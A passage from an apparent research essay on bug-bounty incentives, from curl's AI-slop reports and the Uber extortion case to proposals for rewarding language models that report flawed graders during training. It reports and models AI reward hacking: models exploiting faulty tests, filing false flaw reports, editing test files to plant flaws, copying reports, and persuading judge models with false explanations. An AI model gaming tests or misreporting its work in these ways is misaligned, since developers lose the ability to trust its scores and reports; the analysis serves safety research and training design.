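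Other platforms limit the number of reports directly. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limits for MBB Programs* allows each researcher five open reports at a time and exempts people with a proven record. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. These limits reduce the damage a single account can do, but they also slow down productive researchers. With a limit of five open reports at a time, Joshua Rogers would have had to send curl his list of more than 200 possible faults in at least 40 batches.

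Oyama and colleagues modeled how barriers like these affect a program's costs. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws, and a barrier burdens only the researchers, because attackers don't use the platform. In their main example, stricter rules cut expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If triage were free, the stricter rules would raise the program's costs by 9%, because attackers would reach more flaws first. The rules save money only when triage is expensive enough, and it must be more expensive still for companies that would lose more in a break-in. The researchers who stay face less competition and each succeed more often, so a platform that looked at their average success could conclude that the rules had helped when they had done harm.

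The model is useful for understanding the downsides of barriers, but it can't show whether barriers are worthwhile. As Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, it contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit barriers are supposed to bring, which is fewer such reports.

### Bans, ridicule and declarations

Curl's policy was to ban anyone who sent AI slop and to ridicule them in public. Stenberg said at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, that bans worked badly because a banned person could open a new account the next day. He said ridicule helped somewhat but didn't end the false reports (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Ridicule presumably has little effect on people who don't report under their own names.

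Bugcrowd has tried to close the new-account loophole. Since March 2026 it has permanently banned accounts for "submission farming", or sending masses of low-effort reports in the hope that some will pay. Anyone who wants a banned account back has to appeal and prove their identity. Ten invalid reports in a row bring a 30-day suspension and an identity check, according to Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*. Identity checks shut out researchers who need to stay anonymous and, as Oyama and colleagues note, exclude people in some countries altogether.

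Whether the ten-report rule catches honest people depends on what counts as invalid. If only confirmed vulnerabilities count as valid and each of a researcher's reports has a 15% chance of being one, the chance that her next ten are all invalid is about 20%. If ordinary bugs also count and each report has a 60% chance of being valid, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

Stenberg also added a question to curl's submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. He said it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Admitting AI use could only make the maintainers more suspicious, so reporters had a reason to lie. By spring 2026 even honest answers would not have helped the maintainers pick out bad reports, because good reports showed signs of AI use too. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, has warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright,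 according to Computing.

### Fees and deposits

A fee makes the sender pay for some of the work a report causes. Schechter's 2002 proposal for a rising reward already required testers to cover the cost of processing their reports. Even a small fee could deter someone motivated only by money. If 1 in 100 unchecked reports to curl earned a bounty, a $12 fee would have eliminated the profit from sending them. A careful researcher with a 15% chance of earning a bounty could expect about $170 per report, so the fee would matter little to them.

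People kept suggesting that Stenberg charge a fee to submit reports, but he declined. He said that charging people in many countries is complicated, that refunds and complaints would make more work for the project, and that a fee would put off some people who had found real problems. He thought ending the bounty was better, though he didn't rule out a fee later. Since curl no longer pays for reports, a fee would now mean charging people who are helping the project for free.

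A refundable deposit is easier on honest reporters. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes one in use. A program might require $100, which the researcher gets back if her report is legitimate, even if it turns out to be invalid. She loses it for spam, low-effort work or an inflated severity claim. She has to pay in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, over the Ethereum blockchain, which will deter people who don't already use cryptocurrency. She also has to trust the platform to tell an honest mistake from a lazy one, even though the platform keeps the money if it decides against her. The rules also list AI-generated findings as a reason for losing the deposit, so a researcher who used AI to find a real flaw might not know whether she would get her money back.

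### Checking before a person reads

Triagers could once judge a report partly by how it was written. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that good writing often went with careful analysis, and that anyone can now produce a report in the proper form. At FOSDEM Stenberg listed signs of AI authorship, such as perfect English and excessive politeness, but these don't show whether the flaw exists. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) concludes that reviewers will have to rely more on verifying evidence, for example by running the code meant to demonstrate the flaw.

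Software can do some of this work. The false HTTP/3 report that curl received in May 2025 came with a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The reporter had faked the output, and Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on the report. A text search would have shown in about a second that the function it named didn't exist in curl.

HackerOne's *Human-Augmented Signal* describes a system in which software flags reports that are probably invalid, and an analyst reviews them before the program gets a notification. HackerOne says this helps to provide a "90%+ signal experience". It must be counting more than valid reports as signal, since it put the valid share of submissions at 25% in the year to March 2026.

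GitHub's *Raising the bar* puts more of the burden on researchers by requiring a working demonstration of real harm and telling them to validate the output of any tool they use. Under such rules, triagers can reject true reports. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but triagers closed the reports without payment because it hadn't shown that the keys could be exploited. GitGuardian could only have shown this by attacking the keys' owners.

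Even so, a filter that rejects few valid reports can reduce triage without making careful people less willing to take part, which is a clear advantage over fees, limits and minimum scores. In the model of Oyama and colleagues, a filter works better than a barrier if it wrongly rejects few enough reports, though they add that filters this precise are hard to build.

### Ending payment

A program that stops paying doesn't have to judge anybody, but it loses the reports that only money would have brought in. Oyama and colleagues note that Stenberg had said in 2025 that even a lower reward would put off some highly skilled professionals. Ending payment also doesn't reliably reduce the number of reports. Four days after curl's bounty ended, Stenberg wrote that ending it might not make much difference. Reports then fell for a few weeks before doubling. At FOSDEM, someone from a project that had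 never offered a bounty said its reports had risen by 600% and asked what to do. Stenberg answered that there were many ways to limit reports, but all of them made reporting harder for everyone.

HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that programs have options short of ending payment, though open-source projects may find these options harder to use because the projects are open to everyone and have few resources.

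### False reports from a model

A model in training can't open a new account, and the developer can record every report it makes, which removes one of the main weaknesses of bans and accuracy scores. But a ban would still be a poor solution, because all the reports come from the same model, and a developer that stopped accepting them would lose the true ones along with the false ones. The developer needs to discourage individual false reports, as Laszka's deduction does.

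Without a deduction, the model is in the same position as the researcher who never checks. Take a task with a sound grader, such as the prime task after the developer has corrected the test for 7. Suppose that the model solves the task with chance *s* and that a correct solution scores 1. An honest attempt then earns *s* on average. If the developer wrongly accepts a false report with chance *f*, and the reporting reward is *b*, a false report pays better when

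*f·b* > *s*

Suppose *f* is 0.1 and *b* is 1.14. That value of *b* is roughly what makes reporting as rewarding as exploiting when the developer catches one exploit in five and accepts seven true reports in ten. A false report then earns 0.114 on average, which is more than honest work earns on any task the model solves less than 11.4% of the time. The prime task is easy enough to avoid this problem, but hard tasks will attract false reports. The model may then stop attempting those tasks before it has learned to solve them.

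The developer can subtract a penalty *c* whenever it rejects a report. This works like a deposit that the model always forfeits on rejection, with no currencies or refunds to manage. It lowers the average earnings of both kinds of report:

true report: *q·b* − (1 − *q*)·*c*

false report: *f·b* − (1 − *f*)·*c*

As before, *q* is the chance that the developer accepts a true report. Suppose *b* = 1.2 and *c* = 0.12, with *q* still at 0.7 and *f* at 0.1. On the flawed task, a true report earns 0.84 − 0.036 = 0.804, slightly more than the 0.8 that an exploit earns. On a sound task, a false report earns 0.12 − 0.108 = 0.012, which is less than the 0.02 that honest work earns even when the task is so hard that the model solves it only 2% of the time.

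### How small the margin is

In this example, a true report earns only 0.004 more than an exploit. If the developer accepts 69% of true reports instead of 70%, a true report earns about 0.791, which is less than an exploit earns. Wrongly rejecting four more true reports in every thousand is enough to make exploiting the better choice. Few developers could measure their own accuracy that precisely, let alone keep it constant through a training run.

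There is also a gap on tasks the model never solves, where honest work earns 0 but a false report earns 0.012. Raising the penalty to about 0.133 would reduce that to zero, but it would also reduce what a true report earns to 0.8, the same as the exploit. With a reward of 1.2, no penalty can make true reports earn more than exploits and also make false reports earn less than honest work on every task.

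The developer can tolerate larger changes in *q* and *f* by raising the reward and the penalty together. The average earnings in the table are calculated with *q* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.1. The last two columns show how far *q* could change before exploiting earns more than reporting, and how far *f* could change before false reports earn more than honest work on a task the model solves 2% of the time.

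| Reward *b* | Penalty *c* | True report earns | False report earns | Lowest workable *q* | Highest workable *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 67% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.804 | 0.012 | 69.7% | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.96 | −0.12 | 61% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 52% | 21% |

The last row leaves the most room for error, but a true report there earns more than the 1 that a correct solution earns on a sound task. This would give the model a reason to look for flaws in tasks it could simply do. A reward of 1.5 with a penalty of 0.3 avoids this and still leaves a reasonable margin.

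Even then, an average can hide differences between kinds of flaws. The developer may accept nearly every report as clear as the one about 7, but only half of the reports about arguable flaws, such as a test that expects a function name the task never mentions. With a reward of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.3, a true report of an arguable flaw earns 0.6 on average, so the model does better by exploiting the flaw. The developer loses these reports for much the same reason that the slow checkers drop out of Laszka's program.

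Training will favour whichever kind of false report the developer accepts most often. If the developer accepts 30% of false reports written in a particular style, each receives an average reward of 0.24. On any task the model solves less than 24% of the time, it then gets more reward from filing such a report than from attempting the task, even if the developer's overall error rate looked safe when training began.

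The developer should apply the penalty to every rejected report, even though it will sometimes penalize a true one. Exempting honest mistakes, as Cantina does, might seem fairer, but it would give the model a reason to report falsely again on hard tasks. If a rejected report that looks sincere scores 0, a sincere-looking false report earns 0.15 on average with a reward of 1.5. The model would also learn to make its false reports look sincere.

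Judging reports more accurately helps more than increasing rewards and penalties. A true report earns (*q* − *f*) × (*b* + *c*) more than a false one, so larger rewards and penalties don't help a developer who can't tell the two apart. On a hard task, a false report will often come with a program that fails the tests because the model got the task wrong. Running those tests again can't expose the mistake, but a second, separately written set, like the one suggested earlier for catching exploits, often can. If the attached program fails both sets, the developer can reject the report without anyone reading it.

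Suppose such a check halves *f* to 0.05 and leaves *q* at 0.7. With a reward of 1.2, a penalty of only 0.065 makes false reports lose reward on average on every task, including those the model never solves. A true report earns about 0.82 on average, and *q* can fall to 0.684 before exploiting earns more. That margin is still thin, so the developer would probably also want a somewhat larger reward.

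## Flaws that are made or exploited before they are reported

A penalty for rejected reports doesn't address true reports from people who have already done harm. The reporter may have stolen data through the flaw, copied another researcher's report, or created the flaw. Bounty programs try not to pay these people, with mixed success. A developer training a model has the same problem but more control over it, because the developer can take back the model's score.

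### Uber's $100,000

In 2016 Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre used stolen credentials to download records on about 57 million Uber users, including 600,000 driver's licence numbers. On 14 November they emailed Uber a sample of the data, claimed to have found a major vulnerability and demanded money to delete the rest.

Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through the company's bug bounty program. In return, they signed a confidentiality agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a similar 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to the FTC ten days before he learned of the new breach. He didn't tell the FTC about it.

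The hackers tried the same thing on LinkedIn before Uber had finished paying them, according to *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Uber sent $50,000 on 8 December and another $50,000 on 14 December. On 11 December, the hackers emailed LinkedIn a sample of data from its subsidiary Lynda.com and asked for money. They told LinkedIn to expect a large bill because they had "already helped a big corp which paid close to 7 digits", but LinkedIn didn't pay.

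Both hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, according to the same office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. He appealed, arguing that Uber's agreement with the hackers had authorised their access after the fact, so he had no felony to conceal. Writing for the appeals court in *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) rejected this argument. She wrote that, under the federal hacking law, access is authorised only if the person has permission at the time.

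She gave two practical reasons against retroactive permission. Hackers could steal data, demand a ransom, and insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to make the theft legal. And a company that could grant permission retroactively could also withdraw it, making an honest researcher a criminal for work that was allowed at the time. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the justices declined to hear Sullivan's case, so his conviction stands.

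The case is poor evidence that bounties tempt people into theft. The hackers had used an Amazon access key in a way that disqualified them from Uber's program, as McKeown pointed out at the hearing Courthouse News covered. Uber ignored its own rules because it wanted their silence, and the program let it present a ransom as a bounty. A company that has just lost its customers' data is badly placed to decide whether the thief was really a researcher.

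### Keeping part of the money

Victims of smart contract thefts have also agreed to call part of the loss a bounty. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg manipulated the price of MNGO, the token of the exchange Mango Markets, and took about $110 million. He offered to return some of it if Mango agreed not to press for criminal charges. Mango's members voted to accept, as Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up* reports. He returned about $67 million and kept $47 million, or roughly 41%. Immunefi recommends paying at most 10% of the funds at risk for an honest report.

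Despite the agreement, Mango later sued him, and a jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation. In May 2025 the trial judge vacated two of the convictions, leaving prosecutors to decide whether to retry him on those two charges, and acquitted him on the third (Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the judge found that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district and hadn't proved a material misrepresentation. Neither ground depended on the members' vote, so the ruling doesn't establish that victims can turn a theft into a bounty by agreeing to it.

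Shakeeb Ahmed's case shows how exploiting a flaw first can improve a reporter's bargaining position. In July 2022 he fed false prices to a cryptocurrency exchange and withdrew about $9 million in fees it didn't owe him. The exchange offered to let him keep $800,000. He replied that he would keep $1.8 million, then returned all but about $1.5 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *The lesson from the guilty plea in first U.S. criminal case* (2023). He also sent the exchange details of the flaws on condition that it didn't go to the police, according to Fortune's *Crypto scammer googled can i cross border with crypto* (2023).

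Less than four weeks later, Ahmed attacked a second exchange, Nirvana Finance. Blockworks' *Nirvana hacker sentenced to 3 years after pleading guilty* reports that Nirvana offered him $600,000 to return the money, but he demanded $1.4 million and they reached no deal. He went to prison for three years. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Crema Finance and Nirvana Finance hacker sentenced to three years imprisonment* says that he had led a bug bounty program at Amazon, so he knew how bounties were supposed to work.

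Each exchange had a good reason to negotiate, because recovering most of the money is better than recovering none. But anyone who expects such an offer does better to steal the money before reporting the flaw. Ahmed kept almost twice what the first exchange had proposed because he already held the other $8 million.

### Selling other people's reports

Triagers see valuable reports before anyone has fixed the flaws. In 2022 a HackerOne employee with this access copied researchers' reports and sent them to the affected companies under another name. The employee contacted seven customers outside the platform and collected a few bounties, according to The Hacker News (2022).

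A stolen report looks much like an ordinary duplicate, so a company that receives one has little reason to suspect theft. On 22 June, however, one customer doubted that the resemblance was a coincidence and asked HackerOne to investigate, The Stack reported. According to Security Affairs, HackerOne's access logs showed that only one employee had opened every report that reappeared. HackerOne cut off access within a day for the employee, who had lost their job by the end of the month.

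The employee had been stealing reports for less than three months, and the company found out only because a customer was suspicious. A more careful thief who passed reports to a friend, a few at a time, might have avoided detection for much longer. Nobody knows how common this kind of theft is, since successful thefts would appear in the records as duplicate reports.

### Planting a flaw and then finding it

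A programmer could also write a vulnerability into a product and have a friend report it for the bounty. People have worried about this for as long as the idea of paying for bugs has existed, but well-documented cases are hard to find. That is only weak evidence that it's rare, because a planted flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake, and the programmer would have no reason to admit planting it.

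People can plant flaws in software deliberately. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, had hidden a backdoor in it after about two years of apparently helpful work. The contributor presumably wanted access to other people's computers, which is worth far more than a typical bounty. This may be partly why planting flaws for bounties seems rare. Someone who can get a serious vulnerability into important software has better-paying options, and an employee who does it for a few thousand dollars risks losing their salary.

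Programs usually exclude their own staff and contractors, and often their relatives. Mozilla also excludes anyone who wrote the faulty code or helped contribute it. Version histories record who changed each line and when, so it is easy to check whether the person named on the report changed the code, but not whether that person is a friend of someone who did.

### Leniency and forfeiture

Most programs try to settle in advance what researchers may do, and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. This promise is usually called safe harbour. Researchers must typically use test accounts where they can, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, and not keep other people's data. In the invoice example, a researcher may change one digit and see that a stranger's invoice comes up, but may not download the rest. Researchers who break the rules forfeit both the bounty and the protection.

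A company that offers safe harbour can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy against charging good-faith security research under the federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't cover people who look for flaws to extort the owner. McKeown expressly left open whether a bounty program can authorise access to protected computers, even in advance.

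Suppose the researcher gets carried away and downloads fifty invoices. Under a strict rule she can expect no money and perhaps a lawsuit, so she may well keep quiet, and the shop won't learn about the flaw. This is the main argument for leniency. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe* uses it to criticize the Sullivan ruling, under which a company can no longer protect such a researcher by approving her access afterwards. *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA* (Dinzeo, 2025) reports that the Security Innovation Network, a cybersecurity group, told the court that the decision could discourage both companies and ethical hackers from disclosing flaws. These are predictions by people who work in the field, and they are plausible for someone who downloads fifty invoices but much less so for someone who demands $100,000.

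The case for forfeiture is that people who expect leniency can take advantage of it. If the shop pays the full bounty however many invoices she took, she has no financial reason to stop at one. If it also lets her keep whatever she gained, she has a reason to take as many as possible.

A company can mostly address both concerns by forgiving her without paying her in full. It could promise not to sue if she reports promptly and deletes the invoices, and pay her a smaller bounty or none. She then does better by reporting than by hiding what she did, and would have done better still by stopping at the first invoice. This works only if she can't gain much by staying silent. A reduced bounty won't persuade a thief to return $9 million, so exchanges end up offering far more than their programs would pay, or calling the police.

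### Four ways to score a late report

A developer can put a model's options in the same order. In the original prime task, a hidden test wrongly requires `is_prime(7)` to return False. A model that knows about the test can make a clean report by submitting the correct function and explaining the mistake. It can silently exploit the test by adding a line that returns False for 7. Or it can make a late report by submitting the function with the extra line as its scored answer and then explaining that the test is wrong.

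This example again assumes that the developer catches one silent exploit in five and accepts seven true reports in ten, with a reward of 1.5 for an accepted report and a penalty of 0.3 for a rejected one. On average, a clean report then earns 0.96 and a silent exploit earns 0.8. A correct function without a report earns 0. The amount a late report earns depends on whether the model keeps the exploit's score, the reward or penalty for the report, both or neither.

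The table is based on a group of 16 attempts, with four each of the clean report, the late report, the silent exploit and the correct function without a report. The last three columns show the average reward for each behaviour minus the group average.

| A late report keeps | It earns | Clean report | Late report | Silent exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.96 | +0.03 | +1.03 | −0.13 |
| The exploit's score | 1.00 | +0.27 | +0.31 | +0.11 |
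| The reporting reward | 0.96 | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | +0.52 | −0.44 | +0.36 |

Letting the model keep both is clearly the worst rule for a developer who wants clean reports. It trains the model to exploit every flaw before reporting it. (Confession training, which rewards a model for admitting afterwards what it did, tries to avoid this by scoring the confession separately from the answer.)

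If the model keeps only the exploit's score, late reports still do slightly better than clean ones, because the model is certain to get a 1 when it admits the exploit, while a clean report might be wrongly rejected.

If a model that reports late keeps only the reporting reward, late and clean reports earn the same, so training favors neither. This is tolerable, but there is a loophole if the developer removes the exploit's score only when it accepts the report. A model whose late report is rejected would then lose 0.3 but keep the exploit's score of 1. Late reports would earn 1.26 on average, compared with 0.96 for clean ones. The developer therefore has to remove the exploit's score whether or not it accepts the report.

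Keeping neither gives the largest advantage to both clean reports and silent exploits. A model that has exploited the test earns 0.8 if it says nothing and 0 if it says what it did. Early in training, when exploits are common and clean reports are rare, the model would mainly learn to leave the exploit out of its write-up. The argument for leniency therefore applies here too, even though the model isn't afraid of anything.

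The developer should therefore reward a late report more than a silent exploit and less than a clean report, which with these numbers means between 0.8 and 0.96. If it removed the exploit's score and cut the reporting reward from 1.5 to 1.4, a late report would earn 0.89. The range is narrow, and a small error in estimating how many exploits go unnoticed could eliminate it. Better detection would allow a discount large enough to matter. If the developer caught half of all silent exploits, a silent exploit would earn an average of only 0.5, and the developer could cut the reward for late reports to 1.2, which averages 0.75.

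This assumes that the developer can recognise a late report. A model could report the faulty test without mentioning that its own answer exploits it. In the prime task, a program can check this, because the report has to name the input on which the test and the specification conflict. The program runs the submitted function on that input, 7. If the function returns False, the model exploited the flaw it is reporting, and the report is late. An exploit attached as unscored evidence doesn't make a report late, because the model gains nothing from it.

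A developer is in a much stronger position than Mango or Uber because it can withdraw the exploit's score at any time before the training update, so the model has nothing to bargain with. After the update, the developer can't easily take the reward back, which is another reason to leave reports out of training until someone has checked them.

### Models that can make their own flaws

Suppose the developer has corrected the test so that it requires `is_prime(7)` to return True. A model with permission to edit the test file could restore the mistake and then report it. The report would accurately describe the file. At the same acceptance rate, the model would earn 0.96, more than it earns from honest work on any task it solves less than 96% of the time. The acceptance rate would probably be higher, because the model can choose a flaw that is very easy to prove.

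Models might plant flaws much more often than programmers seem to. A programmer who plants a vulnerability risks their career for a modest sum. A model only has to edit one line, and if it makes such an edit by chance and earns a high score, training makes that kind of edit more likely on every other task where the model has the same permissions.

The simplest protection is to keep the tests where the model can't write to them, and to grade its answer with a separate copy. But many coding tasks require the model to add or change tests, so the developer can't always lock the whole test folder. In those cases, the developer should check every report against a copy of the environment saved before the attempt began, and reject any report of a flaw that isn't in that copy. This check applies Mozilla's authorship rule in a form that software can enforce. It also covers flaws that the model causes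 without touching a test, such as by deleting a file the test needs.

Checking against a clean copy will reject some true reports. In *Avalon-M1*, some faults came from agents interfering with each other's files, and a fault like that might appear only while several agents are running. For these cases, the developer needs a log of which agent changed which file. HackerOne found its thief in a similar way, by checking who had opened the reports.

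Locked files don't help if a model writes the tasks. A developer might have one model write programming tasks and their tests for another to solve. If the writer's score rises when the solver finds a flaw, training will favour writers that plant flaws. If the writer's score doesn't depend on flaw reports, training won't directly favour planting flaws, but it won't favour careful tests either. Lowering the writer's score for each confirmed flaw would encourage careful tests.

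The size of the deduction matters most when a single model writes the task, solves it and receives one combined score. If the model loses 1 point for planting a flaw and gains 1.5 for reporting it, it has a net gain of 0.5 and will learn to plant flaws and report them. The deduction must at least equal the total reporting rewards for the flaw. Keeping the scores separate and using different models to write and solve tasks is safer, because a model may be unusually good at spotting the kind of mistake it would plant.

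A deduction also gives writers a reason to produce vague specifications, which make it hard to prove that any test is wrong. The developer would have to reject vague tasks before training on them.

If a model can read the queue of reports that nobody has acted on yet while it attempts a task, it can copy a report of a confirmed flaw instead of looking for one, much as the HackerOne employee did. The developer should keep models that are attempting tasks from reading the queue, and a model that judges reports shouldn't earn anything for filing them.

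## What has been proposed and tried with AI models

Several people have proposed rewarding models for flaw reports. Researchers have tested parts of the idea by giving models a way to report flawed graders and asking them to use it. OpenAI has separately rewarded a model for admitting its own misbehaviour. But no one seems to have published an experiment that trained a model with a reward for accepted flaw reports. Companies may have tried this privately, or mentioned it in a system card, the long document that accompanies a new model.

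### Dearnaley's proposal

The most detailed plan is Roger Dearnaley's *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, which he calls untested but plausible. His main worry is that models that learn to exploit graders can also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, much as in what researchers call emergent misalignment. The usual explanation is that a helpful and honest assistant wouldn't cheat on a test, so rewarding a model for cheating makes it behave less like one. Dearnaley points out that a helpful and honest person who noticed that a test was easy to cheat on would tell whoever had set it. He would reward models for doing the same:

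1. The model can call a tool to report that a grader is exploitable. It explains the exploit and submits two programs that both look plainly wrong and differ by only a few lines. One fails the tests, and the other uses the exploit to pass.
2. If the demonstration doesn't work, a second model, trained to be an expert reward hacker, receives the report and tries to make the exploit work.
3. A committee of judge models decides whether the exploit matches the report. A human expert confirms accepted reports as soon as possible, and the developer repairs the grader or stops using it.
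4. An accepted report earns more than full marks, perhaps 110%.
5. An occasional rejected report earns neither reward nor penalty. The model attempts the same task again without the option of reporting, and the judges check whether it now uses the exploit it described. If it does, it receives a severe penalty.

Suppose the tests in the prime task check 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the one for 7 is still wrong. A function that calls every odd number prime is incorrect, because 9 isn't prime, but it fails only the test for 7. With an extra line that returns False for 7, it passes every test, although it is now wrong about 7 as well. A judge can see that neither version deserves to pass and that the second passes only because of the extra line.

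Demonstrating an exploit is good proof that a grader accepts wrong answers. But a model has no exploit to demonstrate when a task is impossible to pass, such as one that depends on a file the developer forgot to include, so the judges might reject a true report.

The suggested reward of 110% may also be too low. If the developer catches one exploit in five, as in the earlier examples, reporting earns more than exploiting on average only if the developer accepts more than 73% of true reports. If the developer catches no exploits, it has to accept more than 91%.

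Step 5 creates a bigger problem. An accepted false report earns 1.1 and a rejected one has no effect on training, so training can only encourage false reports. Dearnaley recognises that a model could file reports in the hope that the judges will make a mistake. He would penalise models that report too often, and mix in some tasks with graders that the developer is confident are sound. A report on one of those tasks would immediately suggest that the model is reporting too much.

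The penalty for false reports on tasks known to be sound has to be large if there are few such tasks. Suppose they make up 5% of all tasks, the judges accept one false report in ten on the others, and the model files 100 false reports on tasks it almost never solves. About 95 of the reports concern ordinary tasks and earn roughly 10.5 points in total. To cancel that gain, the other five have to lose at least 2.1 points each, about twice full marks. If only 1% of tasks are known to be sound, the penalty has to be about 11 points. A model that could recognise these tasks would avoid the penalty.

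Dearnaley would also plant tasks with a known exploit, to catch models that use it without reporting it. Roth and colleagues did something similar in their text-based games, and their results suggest that a developer would need many kinds of exploit. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution file, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs. Dearnaley suggests making some of the planted tasks especially difficult. Most models in the games cheated more as the difficulty rose, but Zhong and colleagues found the opposite with flawed coding tests. They suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat.

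He hopes that valid reports will be rare enough for several large models and a person to check each one. This looks optimistic given how many environments the *Avalon-M1* team had to repair. Zarov and colleagues also fixed faults in language-model graders in 11 repositories. Some of these graders timed out or replied without giving a verdict. A committee of judge models would probably need similar repairs.

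### Objections and other versions

A commenter asked Dearnaley how a developer could punish a hack it discovered late, when the model's attempt is too old to train on reliably. He replied that the developer could return to a saved copy of the model from before the hack, correct the score and resume training. He thought this was usually better than training on the old attempts, because reward hacking tends to become common soon after it first appears. But the developer would lose all the training it had done since saving the copy.

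A more serious objection is that rewarding a model for convincing judges may teach it to convince them of false things. The judges then become a second grader that the model could exploit. Zhong and colleagues tested how well Claude models could spot cheating in transcripts. The judges caught 86–89% of it in short programming problems, but only 42–65% in tasks with many files. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task, and the judge accepted its explanation that this kept older programs working. The experiment didn't train any model against the judges. Such training would probably have made them less reliable.

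The developer could test a report, rather than rely on a judge's opinion, by giving the reported exploit to a weaker model and checking whether its scores rise sharply on a random sample of tasks. In the prime task, the weaker model would learn to return False for 7, and its score would rise from 0 to 1. But on a sound task, a clear explanation of how to find the right answer would also raise the weaker model's score, so someone still has to decide whether the report describes an exploit or just gives good advice.

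Another option is to reward only flaws that software can prove, such as access to a file or network that should be off limits. This would cover break-ins and leaked answers, which are among the most serious flaws, but it wouldn't cover a test that expects a wrong answer.

In one version of the bounty, the model sees the score its answer would get before deciding whether to submit the answer or replace it with a flaw report. The score shows whether an exploit worked, so the model can describe the flaw more accurately. But the score also shows when an honest attempt has failed. The model then risks only the penalty if it files a false report, even on a task it usually solves, so the penalty has to be large enough that false reports lose reward on average.

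Another suggestion is to have the model state the probability that its report will be accepted, and to score that forecast. A common method, the Brier score, sets the penalty as the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an accepted report as 1 and a rejected one as 0. The model does best on average by giving its honest estimate.

However, this would favour bad reports if used alone, because their outcomes are easier to predict. An honest forecast of 70% for a true report has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while an honest forecast of 10% for a false report has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The developer would do better to use the forecasts to decide which reports need a more careful judge.

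### Asking models to report

The experiments that come closest to a bounty give models a way to report but no reward for doing so. In the main version of ImpossibleBench, a model whose answer failed received feedback and had to keep trying for a fixed number of turns. Models had instructions to stop if they found a flawed test, but stopping didn't end the attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let a model that found an error in the task end the attempt immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human help.

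On software tasks whose tests contradicted each other, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the unaltered tasks fell only slightly, so the models weren't giving up on every task.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran a more detailed test with eight newer models. She chose nine competition programming problems with known faults in their graders, such as tests that reject some correct answers. Each model attempted each problem five times under every condition, giving 360 runs per condition. In some conditions the models had a tool for reporting problems with the tests, and in some they had a written policy that prohibited hardcoding answers or changing the test files.

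| What the models had | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tool nor the policy | 23.6% | – |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% | – |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| The policy | 9.7% | – |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

Combining the tool and the policy worked best for every model and eliminated cheating in six of the eight. The exceptions were the two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. The combination had no detectable effect on cost or on the share of problems the models solved.

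Gomez counted any change to the test files as cheating, even if the model also solved the problem. In the four conditions that varied the tool and the policy, the model did both in 70 of the 193 cheating runs. In some of those runs, the model may have been repairing a bad test. It should have reported the test, but repairing it is less worrying than faking an answer.

In these results, asking models to report flaws had a very different effect from merely allowing them to. Models could always have mentioned a flaw in their submitted answers. Across all 1,800 runs, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in their submitted answers only 12% of the time. Most of the mentions in submitted answers came from runs with the tool, which invited models to note the problem there.

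The tool came with instructions that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of being told to use it. This matters little to a developer who plans to add a reward, because there are plenty of reports to reinforce either way. With the tool and the policy, 100 runs contained about 26 reports and 5 instances of cheating. The earlier invented example for the prime task had 2 reports and 38 exploits.

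Models also named the real fault in 153 of the 154 reports they sent through the tool. But every problem in these conditions had a fault. Gomez ran nine problems with sound graders, but only without the tool, so her results don't show how often models would report a grader that was working properly. Her models also had nothing to gain from false reports. She cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned models filed false reports to get rid of competitors, so models may abuse a reporting system when it benefits them.

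### Rewarding a model for confessing

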